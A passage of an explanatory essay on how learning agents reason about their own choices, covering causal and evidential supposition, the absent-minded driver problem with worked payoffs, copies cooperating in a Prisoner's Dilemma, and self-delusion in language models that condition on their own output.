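Faults can even correct an agent's unfounded distrust. Wyeth shows that if a fault always has some fixed chance of replacing the chosen act with any given other act, the agent's estimates become accurate for every act, including those it would never have chosen. A swimmer that occasionally slipped off the beach would see itself swim. If faults also made it sink on one jump in five, its q would settle at 0.8, and staying ashore would be the right decision.

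As a compromise, Meulemans and colleagues define agents that plan their next k acts and predict the rest. With k = 2, the swimmer plans to jump and then swim, so it jumps. But a robot with k = 2 plans to enter the room and then clean it, so it enters however often it has misbehaved there, because it takes for granted that it controls the acts within its planning horizon. They prove that the agent's behaviour approaches a subjective equilibrium, without the "sensible off-policy" condition, if its calculations become more and more exact and k grows without limit, which moves the agent towards pure planning.

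### Two moments that look alike

Causal supposition led the swimmer to leave the beach, but it can also keep an agent repeating a bad choice. The agent that always pressed the red button did so because it held its other press fixed. Suppose that such an agent can't tell its two moments of choice apart. Choosing the better act, A, both times yields 2, choosing the worse act, B, both times yields 1, and choosing one of each yields 0.

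Checking every choice does not help an agent that always chooses B, because it reaches both choices and its forecast is right at each. Backward induction works only if the agent remembers what it has done, and this agent can't tell whether it is making its first or second choice.

Under evidential supposition, the agent reasons that the same program is choosing from the same information at both moments, so choosing A now is evidence that it also chooses A at the other moment. On this reasoning, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, so the agent chooses A.

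This depends on the agent treating a choice of A as a sign of its policy rather than an accident. Let x be the small probability that it deliberately chooses A at both moments, and r the small probability that it chooses A by accident at any given moment. If it finds itself choosing A, the probability that its other choice is also A is about x/(x + r), so A is worth about 2x/(x + r), which is more than 1 only if x is greater than r. An agent that thinks it is more likely to choose A by accident than on purpose will stay with B under either kind of supposition.

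Meulemans and colleagues find a similar pattern when two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. If the agents initially assign enough probability to the other player being a copy, they settle on cooperation. An agent that has hypotheses only about its environment can also learn to cooperate, but only by giving weight to the false hypothesis that its own action causes the other player to do the same.

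Economists know a harder version of the problem as the absent-minded driver, from a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver passes two exits that look identical, and at each he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he goes on with probability p at every exit he comes to, his expected payoff is

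4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it is 4/3. He sets out with that plan.

Now he comes to an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose that he reconsiders p for both exits together, while keeping that probability at 3/5. His expected payoff is now

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

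which is highest when p is 1/3. He wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect to learn. If he gave in to this at every exit, he would average 1 instead of 4/3.

Suppose instead that he changes only the choice in front of him and holds the other fixed at 2/3. If he is at the first exit, going on leads to the second, where he expects (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2. Going on is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended this way of reasoning in the same year.

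Holding the other choice fixed gives the driver's problem only one self-consistent answer, which is his best plan. In the problem with A and B, the best answer is also self-consistent, but so is B, which is worse, and an agent that starts with B has no reason to switch.

### Sequence models that condition on their own output

Some of these questions now arise in practice for language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next from everything written so far, including their own output. A model that doesn't distinguish its own words from other people's will treat both as evidence about the situation.

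Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). As an invented example, suppose a model learns from records of experts who know which of two boxes holds a prize and always open that box. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it opens the left box with probability 0.5. In its records, every expert who opened the left box found a prize there. If the model happens to open the left box, it therefore assigns probability 1 to the prize being inside, although the probability is still 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions. They propose that a model should treat its own acts as interventions, which is the same as causal supposition. The model would then learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

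The same mechanism can produce the chess player's pessimism. In records of games between people, a blunder is evidence of a weak player, and weak players go on to make more weak moves. A model that faithfully continued such records could, after one unlucky blunder of its own, predict weak moves from then on and therefore play them.

Meulemans and colleagues, writing four years later, nevertheless chose evidential supposition for their agents, because it allows copies to cooperate and because today's large models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal intervention. Their theorems also suggest that some delusions will fade if such an agent keeps learning from its own history. After opening enough boxes without knowing where the prize was, it would have seen many empty ones and would stop treating its own choice as a sign of where the prize is. But the agent has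 to keep opening boxes for this to happen, and if its delusion were that opening a box would be a disaster, it would leave them shut and learn nothing about them.
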